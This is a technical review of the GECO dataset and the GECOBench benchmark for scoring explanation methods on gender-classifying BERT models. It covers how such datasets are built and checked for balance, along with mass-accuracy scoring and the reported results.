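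The argument is sound within its limits, but Wilming and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,610 sentences contain a stereotype. Some probably contain none, such as a sentence about a man opening a letter. Sorting the sentences by whether they contain a strong stereotype would be useful, since a biased model should do worse on the ones that do.

The choice of famous books on Wikipedia introduces a second kind of prior knowledge. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it may well have seen some of the original sentences or learned the plots. For example, a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* might include the sentence "She rejects Collins's proposal," which becomes "He rejects Collins's proposal" in the male version. A model that had learned the plot could use the name "Collins" as evidence for "she". An attribution that highlighted "Collins" would count as a mistake and look like a trace of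 gender bias, even though the model was drawing on what it had learned about Elizabeth Bennet.

Drechsel and Herbold (2025) avoided Wikipedia for a similar reason when they built GENTER, a dataset of names and pronouns, in *GRADIEND*. They worried that in a sentence about a musician surnamed Jackson, a model would choose the pronoun based on its training data about a famous person. They used BookCorpus instead, a collection of fiction in which first names are common. BERT was trained on books too, but a model is less likely to have memorized details of an obscure novel than facts about a celebrity.

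### Can software do the editing?

Having four people review thousands of sentences takes a lot of work, which is the main reason GECO is small. Wilming and colleagues first tried labelling with GPT-4, but it was inconsistent in identifying names, genders, gendered words and human subjects, and had particular trouble with the subject-only set. They gave up on it because the marks have to be exact. A wrong mark lowers the score of a correct attribution without anyone noticing. However, they give no error rate, and the model they tested dates from 2023. The 2026 article repeats their conclusion without reporting a test of a newer model.

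The oldest automatic method is a swap list, which a program uses to exchange "he" with "she", "father" with "mother" and so on. Drechsel and Herbold describe this as a standard way of reducing bias, in which the swapped sentences are added to the training data so that both genders appear equally often in each context. The method is fast, but some English pronouns have more than one counterpart. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "I saw her dog". A list that always turns "her" into "his" makes "He gave her her coat" into "She gave his his coat". Software that labels parts of speech can solve most of these cases, but not "I saw her duck", which could correctly become either "I saw him duck" or "I saw his duck".

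Swapping also preserves gender differences between the people in a sentence. "He helps her" becomes "She helps him", so both versions contain a masculine and a feminine pronoun. In GECO's all-words set, everyone in a sentence has the same gender, so the versions are "He helps him" and "She helps her". This gives each version a clear label, but it can make the meaning unclear. When "He tells her that she is ill" becomes "He tells him that he is ill", the reader can't tell who is ill. It also turns every husband and wife into two husbands or two wives. The subject-only set needs a different method, because the program has to know which person each pronoun refers to, and a word list doesn't contain that information.

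### Changing the name

Another method changes only the person's name and pronoun. GENTER consists of templates such as "[NAME] explained the vision as best [PRONOUN] could." Users can fill in "Alice" and "she", or "Bob" and "he".

The names in such a dataset must be unambiguous. Drechsel and Herbold started with 133,910 names from government records in four English-speaking countries and kept the 1,697 that occurred at least 20,000 times. They removed 67 that were common for both sexes, such as Skyler, which is female 37.3% of the time and male 62.7% in the records. They then removed 232 that are also ordinary words or the names of other things, such as April, Drew and Florence, which left 1,398.

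One dataset built from BookCorpus avoided most of the problems with swap lists by discarding difficult sentences. A sentence could become a template only if it contained exactly one name, had the matching "he" or "she" somewhere after the name, and did not contain the opposite pronoun. The filter also excluded every sentence with "her", "his", "him", "herself", "himself" or any of 2,421 gendered nouns. This left 83,772 sentences.

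For the last filter, Drechsel and Herbold put 50 female and 50 male names into each template, masked the pronoun, and kept the template only if BERT's top prediction was the correct pronoun every time. Only 27,031 sentences passed, about a third. The filter was sensible for GENTER, which is meant for finding and changing the parts of a model that encode gender, because it removed sentences with hidden clues to gender. It would be a bad filter for testing explanations. If BERT predicts "she" after "Bob" because the sentence is about babies, the filter removes that sentence, even though it shows the kind of error a tester wants attributions to reveal.

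### Languages with gendered endings

Veloso and Schütze (2026) point out in *GKnow* that English lacks grammatical gender, although Wilming and colleagues use that term for what they change. English has lexical gender, which is part of a word's meaning, as in "woman", and social gender, which is a stereotype attached to a word, as in "nurse". In a language with grammatical gender, articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun, so changing the noun's gender means changing those words too.

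In Spanish, for example, "El médico español está cansado" (the Spanish doctor is tired) becomes "La médica española está cansada" for a woman. Four of the five words change. The English sentence doesn't mark gender, so it couldn't be a GECO base sentence. The Spanish sentence is a poor test because too many of its words mark gender. An attribution that gave every word the same importance would still put 80% of the total on marked words.

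In languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, a swap list that changed only the noun would leave the sentence ungrammatical. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues developed a better method in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019). Their software starts with an analysis of how the words in a sentence depend on each other. It changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person, a statistical model identifies which connected words must also change, and another program produces the new forms. The method got 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Across four languages, training on the converted sentences reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average.

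That accuracy was enough for its purpose, because a language model can learn from text with some mistakes in it. In a test of explanations, even infrequent mistakes can matter. Suppose most of the original sentences are about men. The software then writes most of the female versions, so a wrong ending, such as "cansado" after "médica", will appear mainly in sentences labelled female. A classifier may learn to use the mistake as a clue to the label, and an attribution that correctly highlights it will lose points.

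The same thing can happen with any automatic editor in any language. The non-binary class is most at risk, because "he" and "she" sentences can come straight from the source, but a person or a program has to write every "they" sentence.

### Rewriting with a trained model

A program can also learn the edits from examples. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues paid people to rewrite short texts, changing the gender, ethnicity or age of a particular person in each. The resulting dataset, PANDA, contains about 98,000 rewritten texts. They used it to train a language model that takes a text, a word referring to a person and a new attribute, and produces the rewritten text. They then ran this model over a large pre-training corpus and trained FairBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the output.

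A rewriter can be told which person to change, which a swap list can't do, and this is close to what the subject-only set requires. But the rewriter can change any word, whereas a swap list can only change the words on it. For example, the rewriter might replace "The actress wore a dress" with "The actor wore a suit". This may better reflect how people write about men and women, but in a dataset like GECO it would make "dress" and "suit" evidence for the label and bring back the stereotype that the matching was supposed to remove.

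General-purpose language models can rewrite sentences from instructions alone, without training examples. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to write neutral versions of sentences about men and women, replacing the gendered words and preserving the meaning. The best of several prompts, tested on 100 human-annotated sentences, was right 96% of the time. Most of its errors were small cases of neutralising too much rather than missing a gendered word. The resulting dataset, GCGender, has 4,176 sentences.

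You and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a larger set from lists of gendered words and their neutral equivalents. This set, InclusiveGender, has 8,600 sentences for each of three categories. Each sentence had to contain exactly one gendered term and at least one matching pronoun, because a word like "actor" can be masculine or neutral by itself. Two annotators then checked 200 sentences from each dataset:

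| Share of sentences (annotator 1 / annotator 2) | GCGender | InclusiveGender |
|---|---|---|
| Gender matches the label | 95.5% / 97.0% | 99.5% / 100% |
| Conflicting signs of gender | 3.0% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Grammatical | 98.5% / 97.5% | 96.5% / 99.0% |

These results were good enough for You and colleagues to find out which parts of a model respond to gender, but they are still some way from what GECO needs. An error rate of 4% would affect about 64 of 1,610 base sentences. Neutralising too much is also a more serious error than it sounds, because it can make extra words depend on the label. For example, if a model rewrites "her mother tongue" as "their native language", the words "native" and "language" appear only in the neutral version.

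In GCGender, ChatGPT wrote the gendered sentences and Llama rewrote the neutral ones, so a classifier might partly be distinguishing the two models' styles. The sentences about men are also not copies of the sentences about women, so the counting argument doesn't apply to those two classes.

Combining methods would probably work better today. A language model could propose the versions, a simple program could compare them word by word and flag every difference that isn't on a list of permitted replacements, and people could read only the doubtful cases. The comparison would catch "native language" but not a "her" that the model had assigned to the wrong person, so the subject-only set would still need human readers.

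### What a pronoun leaves out

Wilming et al. acknowledge that their scheme oversimplifies gender by reducing it to changes of pronoun, and that this could reinforce ideas of gender that leave many people out. They added the non-binary versions partly to counteract historical gender norms. But a sentence with "they" may not be about a non-binary person, because English speakers also use the word for groups and for someone whose gender they don't know or don't want to mention. "They touch the heart of their Aunt" most naturally describes several nieces and nephews. You et al. call such sentences "gender-neutral", which seems more accurate, since the words don't specify a gender. Some non-binary people also use "he" or "she", or newer pronouns such as "xe", and GECO's labels can't represent them.

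The pronoun scheme removes names, but datasets that keep them have to guess gender from them. Veloso and Schütze, like other researchers, treat "Mary" as a factual sign of a woman, while conceding that inferring gender from a name can be inaccurate. In GECO, a sentence's label depends only on its words and makes no claim about a real person. This is an advantage of the pronoun scheme, as long as readers keep it in mind when they interpret the results. A classifier trained on GECO has learned to tell "he", "she" and "they" apart, which is a much narrower task than recognising gender in text.

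Wilming and colleagues warn that someone could use GECO to build or evaluate systems intended to classify people by gender, and they state that the dataset is meant only for studying whether attributions are correct. They can't do much to enforce this, since Wikipedia's licence lets anyone adapt and redistribute the text. But GECO would give such a developer little help. A short list of pronouns would classify the all-words set nearly as well as a model trained on it, and both would reveal only the gender of the people in a text, not of the person who wrote it. A more likely misuse is to cite a high score on GECO as evidence that a system can identify people's gender.

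## How can one check that the dataset is really balanced?

The counting argument guarantees balance only if every base sentence has one version per class and the versions match. People make mistakes when they write thousands of sentences by hand, so the finished dataset needs checking. Wilming and colleagues checked theirs with a co-occurrence measure, which counts how often gendered words appear in the same sentence as other words.

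Let A be a list of gendered terms ("she", "her", "he", "they" and so on) and V the list of all other words in the dataset. For a set of sentences D, the measure is

C(D) = Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{w∈V} Σ_{a∈A} 1ₓ(a, w)

where 1ₓ(a, w) is 1 if sentence x contains both a and w, and 0 otherwise. Each class then gets its share of the total. For the female sentences this is

bias(D_F) = C(D_F) / [C(D_F) + C(D_M) + C(D_NB)]

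A perfect score is 1/3 with three classes and 1/2 with two. The results for both GECO releases are below. For 2024, Wilming and colleagues give only the female share, so the male share is the remainder.

| Set | Female | Male | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-words, 2024 | 0.499 | 0.501 | none |
| Subject-only, 2024 | 0.476 | 0.524 | none |
| All-words, 2026 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Subject-only, 2026 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

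Wilming and colleagues attribute the uneven shares in the subject-only set to labelling errors and to leaving words for other people unchanged, which they expected to cause some deviation. The second reason is hard to follow, because an unchanged word such as "aunt" appears in all three versions and normally adds the same number of pairs to each. Shares of 0.36 and 0.30 mean that the male versions contain about a fifth more pairs than the non-binary ones. If labelling errors are responsible, there must be a lot of them.

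Some of the gap may be harmless, because the formula counts each term only once per sentence. The invented sentence "She gave her her coat", where the coat belongs to the giver, contains two different gendered terms and two other words, which makes four pairs. "He gave her his coat" and "They gave her their coat" each contain three gendered terms, which makes six pairs. The female share is then 0.25, although "gave" and "coat" are balanced across the three sentences. Such repetition could lower the female share, but it doesn't explain why the non-binary share is the lowest. Anyone who uses the subject-only set should find the cause first.

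### Equal totals with a perfect stereotype

The measure can also give a perfect score to a badly unbalanced dataset. Suppose a dataset consists of "She cleaned the kitchen", "He repaired the car" and "They opened the letter". Each sentence has one gendered term and three other words, so each class has three pairs. Writing all three versions of each sentence would balance the dataset, but the score would stay the same because each class would have nine pairs.

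| | Three unmatched sentences | Nine matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in each class | 3 | 9 |
| Share of each class | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best accuracy without the pronouns | 100% | 33% |

In the unmatched dataset, "kitchen" appears only with "she" and "car" only with "he", so a classifier can ignore the pronouns and still classify every text correctly. The measure adds up the pairs before it compares the classes, so the surplus of "kitchen" in one class cancels the surplus of "car" in another.

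For each sentence, the formula multiplies the number of different gendered terms by the number of different other words. The result depends only on these counts, not on which words appear. Replacing every noun in the male sentences with one that never occurs in the female sentences would not change the score. The measure does detect cruder faults, such as missing versions or a class whose sentences are much longer. Wilming and colleagues call it rudimentary. GECO's claim to balance therefore depends on the matching, which a tester can check directly.

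### Blanking out the marked words

Dhaini and colleagues argue in a footnote that GECO is unbiased because masking the marked words would make the male and female sentences in each pair identical. In COMPAS, they say, the remaining details about a defendant would still give some clue to gender. They did not test this argument experimentally, but it would be easy to do so.

The simplest form of the test needs no classifier. A program collects all sentences with the same base-sentence number and checks that there is exactly one per class. It then replaces each unbroken run of marked words with a single blank and compares the remaining text. With one blank per word, the number of blanks would reveal the two-word term "Parent's Sibling". If the remaining texts are identical for every base sentence, the unmarked words carry no information about the label, so they need no further test. The same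 program can also check for the opposite mistake, a marked word that stays the same in every version.

If some texts differ, a tester can train a classifier on the blanked sentences and measure its accuracy on blanked test sentences to see how much the differences matter. When all three versions of a sentence are identical, the classifier has to give them the same label, so it gets exactly one right. If this is true throughout GECO's 966 test sentences, the classifier gets exactly 322 right. Any other number means that some of the versions differ.

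This test could also settle whether GECO's files mark verbs that change with "they". Suppose they don't. Then "▁ think about the war" is recognisably non-binary, while the male and female versions both read "▁ thinks about the war". The classifier can get the non-binary version right every time and one of the other two, which makes two out of three. If a share p of the base sentences has such a verb, the best possible accuracy is

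(1 + p) / 3

An accuracy of 60% would therefore suggest that at least 80% of the sentences contain an unmarked verb that gives the class away.

Low classifier accuracy is weaker evidence of balance than identical texts, because the classifier may have failed to learn. The tester should also train the same kind of classifier on the full sentences. If it does well on those but falls to chance on the blanked ones, the low accuracy is stronger evidence that the dataset is balanced.

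Dhaini and colleagues validated their stereotype dataset by checking a subset of the sentences by hand and by observing that models could learn the task. BERT labelled more than 99% of the full test sentences correctly. This shows that the sentences contain enough information to determine the label, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that the dataset is balanced, because an accidental clue to the label in the unmarked words would produce equally good results.

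The blanking test shows only that a classifier needs the marked words to classify the texts correctly, not that it uses them. Researchers who work with planted words test that separately.

### Testing words one at a time

In most datasets the classes aren't copies of each other, so some words will be more common in one class by chance. *Competency Problems* (2021), by Gardner and colleagues, offers a way to find words whose imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. A competency problem is a task in which no single word should give any information about the label. Gardner and colleagues argue that this reasonably describes complex language understanding. GECO as a whole is not a competency problem, since "she" reveals the label, but none of its unmarked words should give any information about the label.

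For a word that occurs in n sentences, let p̂ be the share of those sentences that have a given label, and p₀ the share one would expect if the word had no connection with the label. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The further z is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance. But anyone who runs thousands of these tests will get some large values by luck. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a dataset for testing whether programs can recognise commonsense knowledge, applies the method to a vocabulary of 3,852 words at a significance level of 0.01. Chance alone would flag about 39 of them. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which reduces the probability of flagging any given word by chance to less than three in a million. The corrected test flagged 83 words. *CKBP v2* leaves out words that occur fewer than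 20 times, and concludes that the flagged words are too infrequent to do much damage.

The correction prevents false alarms but also causes the test to miss real faults. Suppose a three-class dataset has a vocabulary of the same size, and "kitchen" occurs in 30 of its sentences. A balanced dataset would have ten in each class. The corrected test would flag the word only if at least 23 of the 30 sentences were female. The test would miss a word that appeared only in female sentences if it occurred fewer than 12 times, and many words are that rare in a dataset with 1,610 base sentences.

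Matched versions allow a much stricter check, because every unmarked word must occur equally often in every class. Counts of 11, 10 and 9 for "kitchen" prove that something went wrong, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The statistical test is more useful for datasets without exact copies, such as GCGender.

The tester has to leave out the marked occurrences of a word before counting. Otherwise the subject-only set would fail even if it had no errors, because "her" is marked in some sentences and unmarked in others. Wilming and colleagues show correlations with the label for only the ten most strongly correlated words in each set, so those correlations can't replace this count. A mistake would show up in the weaker correlations further down the list.

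Checking words separately also misses combinations. Suppose the female sentences are about cleaning kitchens and repairing cars, and the male ones are about cleaning cars and repairing kitchens. "Cleaned", "repaired", "kitchen" and "car" each occur equally often in both classes, yet the verb and noun together determine the label. A classifier trained on the blanked sentences could learn this, so the blanking test can detect imbalances that word counts miss.

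### Which side of the split?

Randomly splitting sentences into training and test sets can separate versions of the same base sentence. If a program assigns each sentence to the training set with a probability of 80%, all three versions of a base sentence end up in the same set with a probability of 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so nearly half of the base sentences would have their versions split between the sets. With two versions, 32% of the base sentences would be split, and about one in five training sentences would lack its partner.

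Dhaini and colleagues divided their datasets 80/20 "with balanced classes". This doesn't guarantee that pairs stay together, because a program can draw equal numbers of male and female sentences without checking which ones belong together. The sizes that Wilming and colleagues report for GECO don't show whether versions of the same sentence were kept together either, since drawing at random within each class would give the same sizes. One can check this by comparing the base-sentence numbers in the training and test files, since none should occur in both.

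The two texts in a pair are near-copies with different labels, so splitting them between the training and test sets is more likely to lower test accuracy than to inflate it, as near-copies usually do. A classifier that has memorised "cooked in the kitchen" as female will get the male version wrong. On blanked text with two classes, it can score well below 50%, so accuracy clearly below chance is a sign that pairs were split.

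Separating the versions also makes the scores unreliable. If the training set contains only the female version of a sentence about a kitchen, an attribution that highlights "kitchen" loses points even though it may be right about both the classifier and its training data.

### Does one class sound odd?

Blanking the marked words can't reveal problems with how they fit the rest of the sentence. "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling" sounds strange, and a classifier might learn to label strange sentences as non-binary. It would then be using the whole sentence, so a faithful attribution would assign some importance to unmarked words.

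Wilming and colleagues checked the grammar of the sentences, but they do not report how natural the versions sound in each class. An overall figure wouldn't be enough, because a dataset in which 98% of sentences are grammatical could have 98% in every class, or 100% in two classes and 94% in the third. Only in the second case would grammatical errors help identify the class.

A better test would mix the versions, show each rater only one version of any base sentence, and ask for separate ratings of grammar and naturalness. For each base sentence, the tester would then compare the average ratings of its versions, so that a clumsy original doesn't count against any one class.

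A language model can do a cheaper version of this check. In 2024 Wilming and colleagues scored the male and female sentences using BERT's original task of predicting masked words, and found no strong difference between the two. They were looking for bias in their models, but the result for unmodified BERT also suggests that neither class sounds much odder than the other. They ran this test before adding the non-binary versions, which are the most likely to sound odd. A low score for "He cooks in the kitchen" might also reflect a stereotype that BERT has learned rather than a problem with the English. Human raters have stereotypes too, so it would help to ask them specifically about wording.

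### Would other annotators make the same changes?

To measure agreement, which Wilming and colleagues did not do, at least two people have to edit and mark the same sentences independently. The percentage of words on which they agree is a poor measure, because most words are obviously unmarked. Suppose two annotators work through 2,000 words. Each marks 200, but only 150 of these are the same. They disagree about 100 words, so their raw agreement is 95%, which sounds excellent even though a quarter of each person's marks are missing from the other's. If they had marked 10% of the words at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

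κ = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.72

The subject-only set needs this check most, especially its sentences with two women or two men. Two new annotators could mark a couple of hundred of these from scratch without redoing the whole dataset.

Disagreement between annotators is less damaging in GECO than in a dataset of human rationales, where the marks are only opinions. Suppose an annotator misreads "She takes her to her sister" and changes a pronoun that refers to the other woman. As long as the annotator also marks that pronoun, the marks still fit the data, because the word now changes with the label. The sentence may now mean something different, and the dataset no longer follows its own rule about subjects, but the unmarked words remain balanced. A changed word without a mark is more serious, but the blanking program can find it without human judgment.

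### A checklist

The most important checks also take the least work. This order of checks applies to a dataset with three matched versions of each sentence. For datasets without exact copies, the classifier and the corrected word tests come first.

| Check | Result to expect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Group the versions, blank out the marked words and compare | One version per class, identical remaining text | Odd wording, misread pronouns |
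| 2. Compare base-sentence numbers in the training and test files | No number in both | Errors within a version |
| 3. Count unmarked words by class, separately for training and test | Equal counts for every word | Combinations of words |
| 4. Train a classifier on the blanked text | Exactly one third correct | Clues the classifier fails to learn |
| 5. Rate grammar and naturalness by class | No consistent difference between versions | Oddness that raters don't notice |
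| 6. Have new annotators mark a sample independently | High kappa, including sentences with two people of one gender | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| 7. Compute the co-occurrence shares | About 0.33 per class | Any stereotype that another one cancels out |

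## How are explanations scored on GECO, and what did the scores show?

Once a dataset has passed these checks, a tester can use its marked words to score explanations. For GECOBench, Wilming and colleagues trained classifiers on GECO, ran attribution methods on the test sentences and scored each explanation by mass accuracy, the share of its total importance that falls on the marked words. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced this score for images in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They asked a neural network questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and measured how much of each heat map lay on the object asked about.

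For a sentence of d tokens, mass accuracy is

MA = Σⱼ sⱼ hⱼ

where hⱼ is 1 if token j belongs to a marked word and 0 otherwise. The importance scores sⱼ are rescaled so that none is negative and they add up to 1. A score of 1 therefore means that all the importance is on marked words.

In an example from Wilming and colleagues, a four-word sentence has two marked words, and the explanation gives 0.9 to one of them, 0 to the other and 0.1 to an unmarked word. The explanation scores 0.9 because mass accuracy doesn't penalise omissions. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), a benchmark for image explanations, adopted mass accuracy because it doesn't penalise omissions and because it uses the whole attribution instead of only the highest-ranked features.

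### Scoring one sentence by hand

Gradient-based methods return a number for each of the 768 entries in a token's embedding. Wilming and colleagues add these up, take the absolute value, and divide by the total for the sentence. They then add the shares of each word's sub-words, so that "bench" and "mark" give one score for "benchmark".

The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that the software splits "touches" in two.

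| Token | Sum over the embedding | Without sign | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| touch | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| es | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| heart | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| of | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| her | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Aunt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the all-words set, "She", "her" and "Aunt" are marked, so the mass accuracy is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.70. In the subject-only set, "Aunt" is unmarked, and the same explanation scores 0.55.

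Dropping the signs loses the direction of each word's effect. In this example, "heart" lowers the classifier's score for "female", but it counts as much as a word that raises the score by the same amount. The order of the steps also affects the result. If the tester added the two halves of "touches" before dropping the signs, they would cancel, and the all-words score would rise from 0.70 to 0.78.

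The first step, which reduces 768 numbers to one, can matter even more. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and a method gave "she" the values 0.3 and 0.1 and "kitchen" the values 0.6 and −0.5. Adding each word's values before dropping the signs gives 0.4 and 0.1, so "she" gets 80% of the importance. Dropping the signs first gives 0.4 and 1.1, which lowers its share to 27%. Arras and colleagues had the same problem with the three color values of a pixel. They found no consensus in the literature on how to combine them, so they tried ten ways and reported the best for each method. Wilming and colleagues used a single rule, which is simpler but may suit some methods better than others.

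### What would random scores get?

A mass accuracy of 0.3 means little until one knows what guessing would achieve. Wilming and colleagues therefore include a baseline that gives every token a random number between 0 and 1. After rescaling, the shares add up to 1 and no token is favoured over another, so each of the d tokens gets 1/d on average. If m of them are marked, the expected score is

E[MA] = m / d

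"Paul loves his dog" has four words, two of them marked, so random scores get 0.5 on average. "Paul loves the dog" has one marked word, so random scores get 0.25. Real GECO sentences are longer and end with a full stop, which also counts as a token. In a 20-token sentence with two marked tokens, random scores get 0.10.

The subject-only set has fewer marked words, so its chance level is lower. Most methods scored below 0.25 on this set and often above 0.25 on the all-words set. Wilming and colleagues point out that fewer marked words make the classifiers less accurate, which affects the explanations. That is probably true, but part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated and would remain if the classifiers were equally accurate. For example, the same explanation of "She touches the heart of her Aunt" scores 0.15 lower on the subject-only set than on the all-words set.

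It isn't obvious how to correct for this. Chance is 3/8 = 0.375 for that sentence in the all-words set and 2/8 = 0.25 in the subject-only set. Dividing each score by chance gives 1.9 and 2.2, so the explanation looks better on the subject-only set. The formula behind Cohen's kappa gives 0.52 and 0.40, so the explanation looks worse on that set. Comparing methods or models within one set is safer, because the chance level is the same for all of them as long as the tester scores them on the same sentences.

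### A baseline that ignores the classifier

The second baseline measures how strongly each word goes with the label in the data. Wilming and colleagues call it the Pattern Variant. It gives word j the score

sⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, y)

where y is the label and xⱼ is the word's tf-idf value, a count that gives more weight to words found in few sentences. The score doesn't depend on any model, and a word gets the same score wherever it appears.

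For example, take plain word counts and two equally large classes, with male coded as 1 and female as −1, so that the average label is 0. If "he" occurs once in every male sentence and in no female ones, its covariance with the label is ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5. If "his" occurs in 40% of male sentences and no female ones, its covariance is 0.2. "Kitchen" occurs equally often in both classes, so its covariance is 0. "He" and "his" therefore receive all the importance in "He cooks in his kitchen", which gives a perfect score.

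This baseline is close to an answer key. Wilming and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, which is sensible for testing whether a method highlights words associated with the label. But it contains no information about the classifier, so a method can score below it either by making mistakes or by correctly highlighting an unmarked word that the classifier used.

The formula can also fail with three classes. Suppose a tester codes female as 0, male as 1 and non-binary as 2. The average label is 1, and so is the label of every sentence with "he", so the covariance of "he" with the label is zero. The baseline would then give no weight to the most informative word in every male sentence. Computing a separate covariance for each class ("male" against "not male", and so on) avoids this.

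### Six models

The experiment compares five variants of BERT that differ in which layers were trained on GECO. It also includes a small model trained only on GECO, with embeddings of 64 numbers and a single attention layer, which mixes information between tokens. Every model except the untrained BERT has a newly trained output layer. The accuracies are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

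| Model (name in GECOBench) | Embeddings | Attention layers | Learning rate | Accuracy, all-words (%) | Accuracy, subject-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT (BERT-ZS) | unchanged | unchanged | none | 65.2 ± 0.0 | 56.6 ± 0.0 |
| Output-only BERT (BERT-C) | unchanged | unchanged | 0.01 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 90.2 ± 0.4 |
| New-embedding BERT (BERT-CE) | trained from scratch | unchanged | 0.0001 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.2 |
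| Tuned-embedding BERT (BERT-CEf) | fine-tuned | unchanged | 0.01 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 97.4 ± 0.3 |
| Fully tuned BERT (BERT-CEfAf) | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 0.000005 | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.2 |
| Small model (OLA-CEA) | trained from scratch | trained from scratch | 0.01 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 85.1 ± 14.6 |

The accuracy of 56.6% suggests that these models were tested on three classes, not two. Classifying 547 of the 966 sentences in the three-class test set correctly gives 56.6%, but no possible score on the 644 sentences in the two-class test set rounds to that figure.

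The small model's result on the subject-only set averages very different runs. For example, four runs at 92.4% and one at 55.9% would produce it. At least one run must have scored below 75%, so some of the explanations for this model and set come from a classifier that had not learned the task well.

### Which methods did best?

Wilming and colleagues tested eight methods: saliency (the plain gradient), gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Gradient SHAP, DeepLift and guided backpropagation. Kernel SHAP is the version of SHAP that samples sets of words. Gradient SHAP is closely related to integrated gradients and averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the real input. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the tokens. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards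 negative signals on the way back through the network.

On BERT, integrated gradients did best overall, with LIME and Gradient SHAP close behind. None of the eight methods matched the covariance baseline. In the 2024 version of the experiment, the other five methods did about as well as random scores, or only slightly better, on the subject-only set.

Some of these failures may have technical causes. Wilming and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, which for their Kernel SHAP software meant evaluating only 25 altered copies of an input. LIME's original code evaluates 5,000. Because 25 copies are very few for scoring 20 tokens, Kernel SHAP's poor result may not be good evidence about the method itself. Arras and colleagues explain that guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation only at ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. BERT uses a smoother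 function instead, so the method should reduce to the ordinary gradient.

Explanations of the small model scored much higher. Gradient times input, one of the weak methods on BERT, was the best of the eight methods here and came very close to the covariance baseline.

Among the BERT variants, the two with changed embeddings and unchanged attention layers had the best explanations on the all-words set. Fully tuned BERT, which had the most layers trained on GECO, scored about as low as output-only BERT, which had the fewest. Which layers change therefore seems to matter more than how many. Wilming and colleagues instead summarise the results as a general dependence on the amount of retraining, which doesn't fit this ranking.

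The effect also appears in single sentences. In the female test sentence with the name "Bella", gradient times input gives high importance to "she" for new-embedding BERT but ranks "Bella" higher for fully tuned BERT.

### From a low score to a biased model

To follow the effect of training, Wilming and colleagues divide each score by the score that the same method gets on untrained BERT:

RMA = MA / MA(untrained BERT)

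Relative mass accuracy is an explanation method's mass accuracy on trained BERT divided by its mass accuracy on untrained BERT. For example, a method that scores 0.20 on untrained BERT and 0.30 on trained BERT has a relative mass accuracy of 1.5. Dividing largely cancels the effect of sentence length and the number of marked words, which makes different methods and datasets easier to compare.

Wilming and colleagues use this ratio to define explanation bias. Unmarked words carry no information about the label in GECO, so any importance assigned to them must have another source. Wilming and colleagues consider two sources, which are suppressors (inputs unrelated to the label that a model uses to cancel noise) and pre-training bias, such as an association between kitchens and women. They argue that the variants' explanations differ even though the variants are equally accurate, and that changing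 the embeddings helps most. They conclude that BERT's embeddings contain significant bias that affects the explanations.

The ratio alone can't support this conclusion. Untrained BERT has not learned to classify gender, so there is little reason for its attributions to concentrate on pronouns. Training should raise the score even if BERT started with no gender bias. The argument therefore depends on the differences between the trained models.

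The small model was trained only on GECO, so it can't have learned an association between kitchens and women from other text. Yet only gradient times input came close to the covariance baseline on this model, and the other seven methods fell further short. At least part of the shortfall must therefore have a cause other than associations learned from other text.

The small model's explanations were still better than BERT's, as one would expect if pre-training did harm. But the two models also differ in depth, embedding size and length of training (200 passes through the data against 20). The small model has one attention layer instead of twelve, so there are far fewer steps between a word and the output. Gradient times input is exact for a linear model but can be very inaccurate for a deep network. A fairer test would train a full-sized BERT on GECO from random starting values, or pre-train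 the small model.

#### Were the models equally accurate?

On the all-words set, fully tuned BERT reached 99.7% accuracy and the two variants with changed embeddings reached 99.8%, yet their explanations differed clearly. In 2024, the two variants with changed embeddings had better explanations than output-only BERT and fully tuned BERT, even though they were slightly less accurate (98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 99.2% and 99.4%). Accuracy therefore doesn't explain how the models' explanations ranked on this set.

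On the subject-only set, however, output-only BERT misclassifies 9.8% of the sentences and fully tuned BERT 1.2%. Wilming and colleagues (2024) scored only correctly classified sentences, but this doesn't correct for the difference, because a weaker model is then scored on an easier selection. When they included the misclassified sentences, the scores fell, especially on the subject-only set.

The results for this set also changed between the two versions of the study. In 2024, Wilming and colleagues found it hard to see a reliable trend and based their conclusion on the all-words set. In 2026, they report a consistent pattern in relative mass accuracy on both sets. Dividing by the score on untrained BERT can't have produced this pattern, because for each method it divides every variant's score by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking. Either the retrained models produced the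 pattern, or the division made an existing one easier to see.

#### What else changes with the embeddings?

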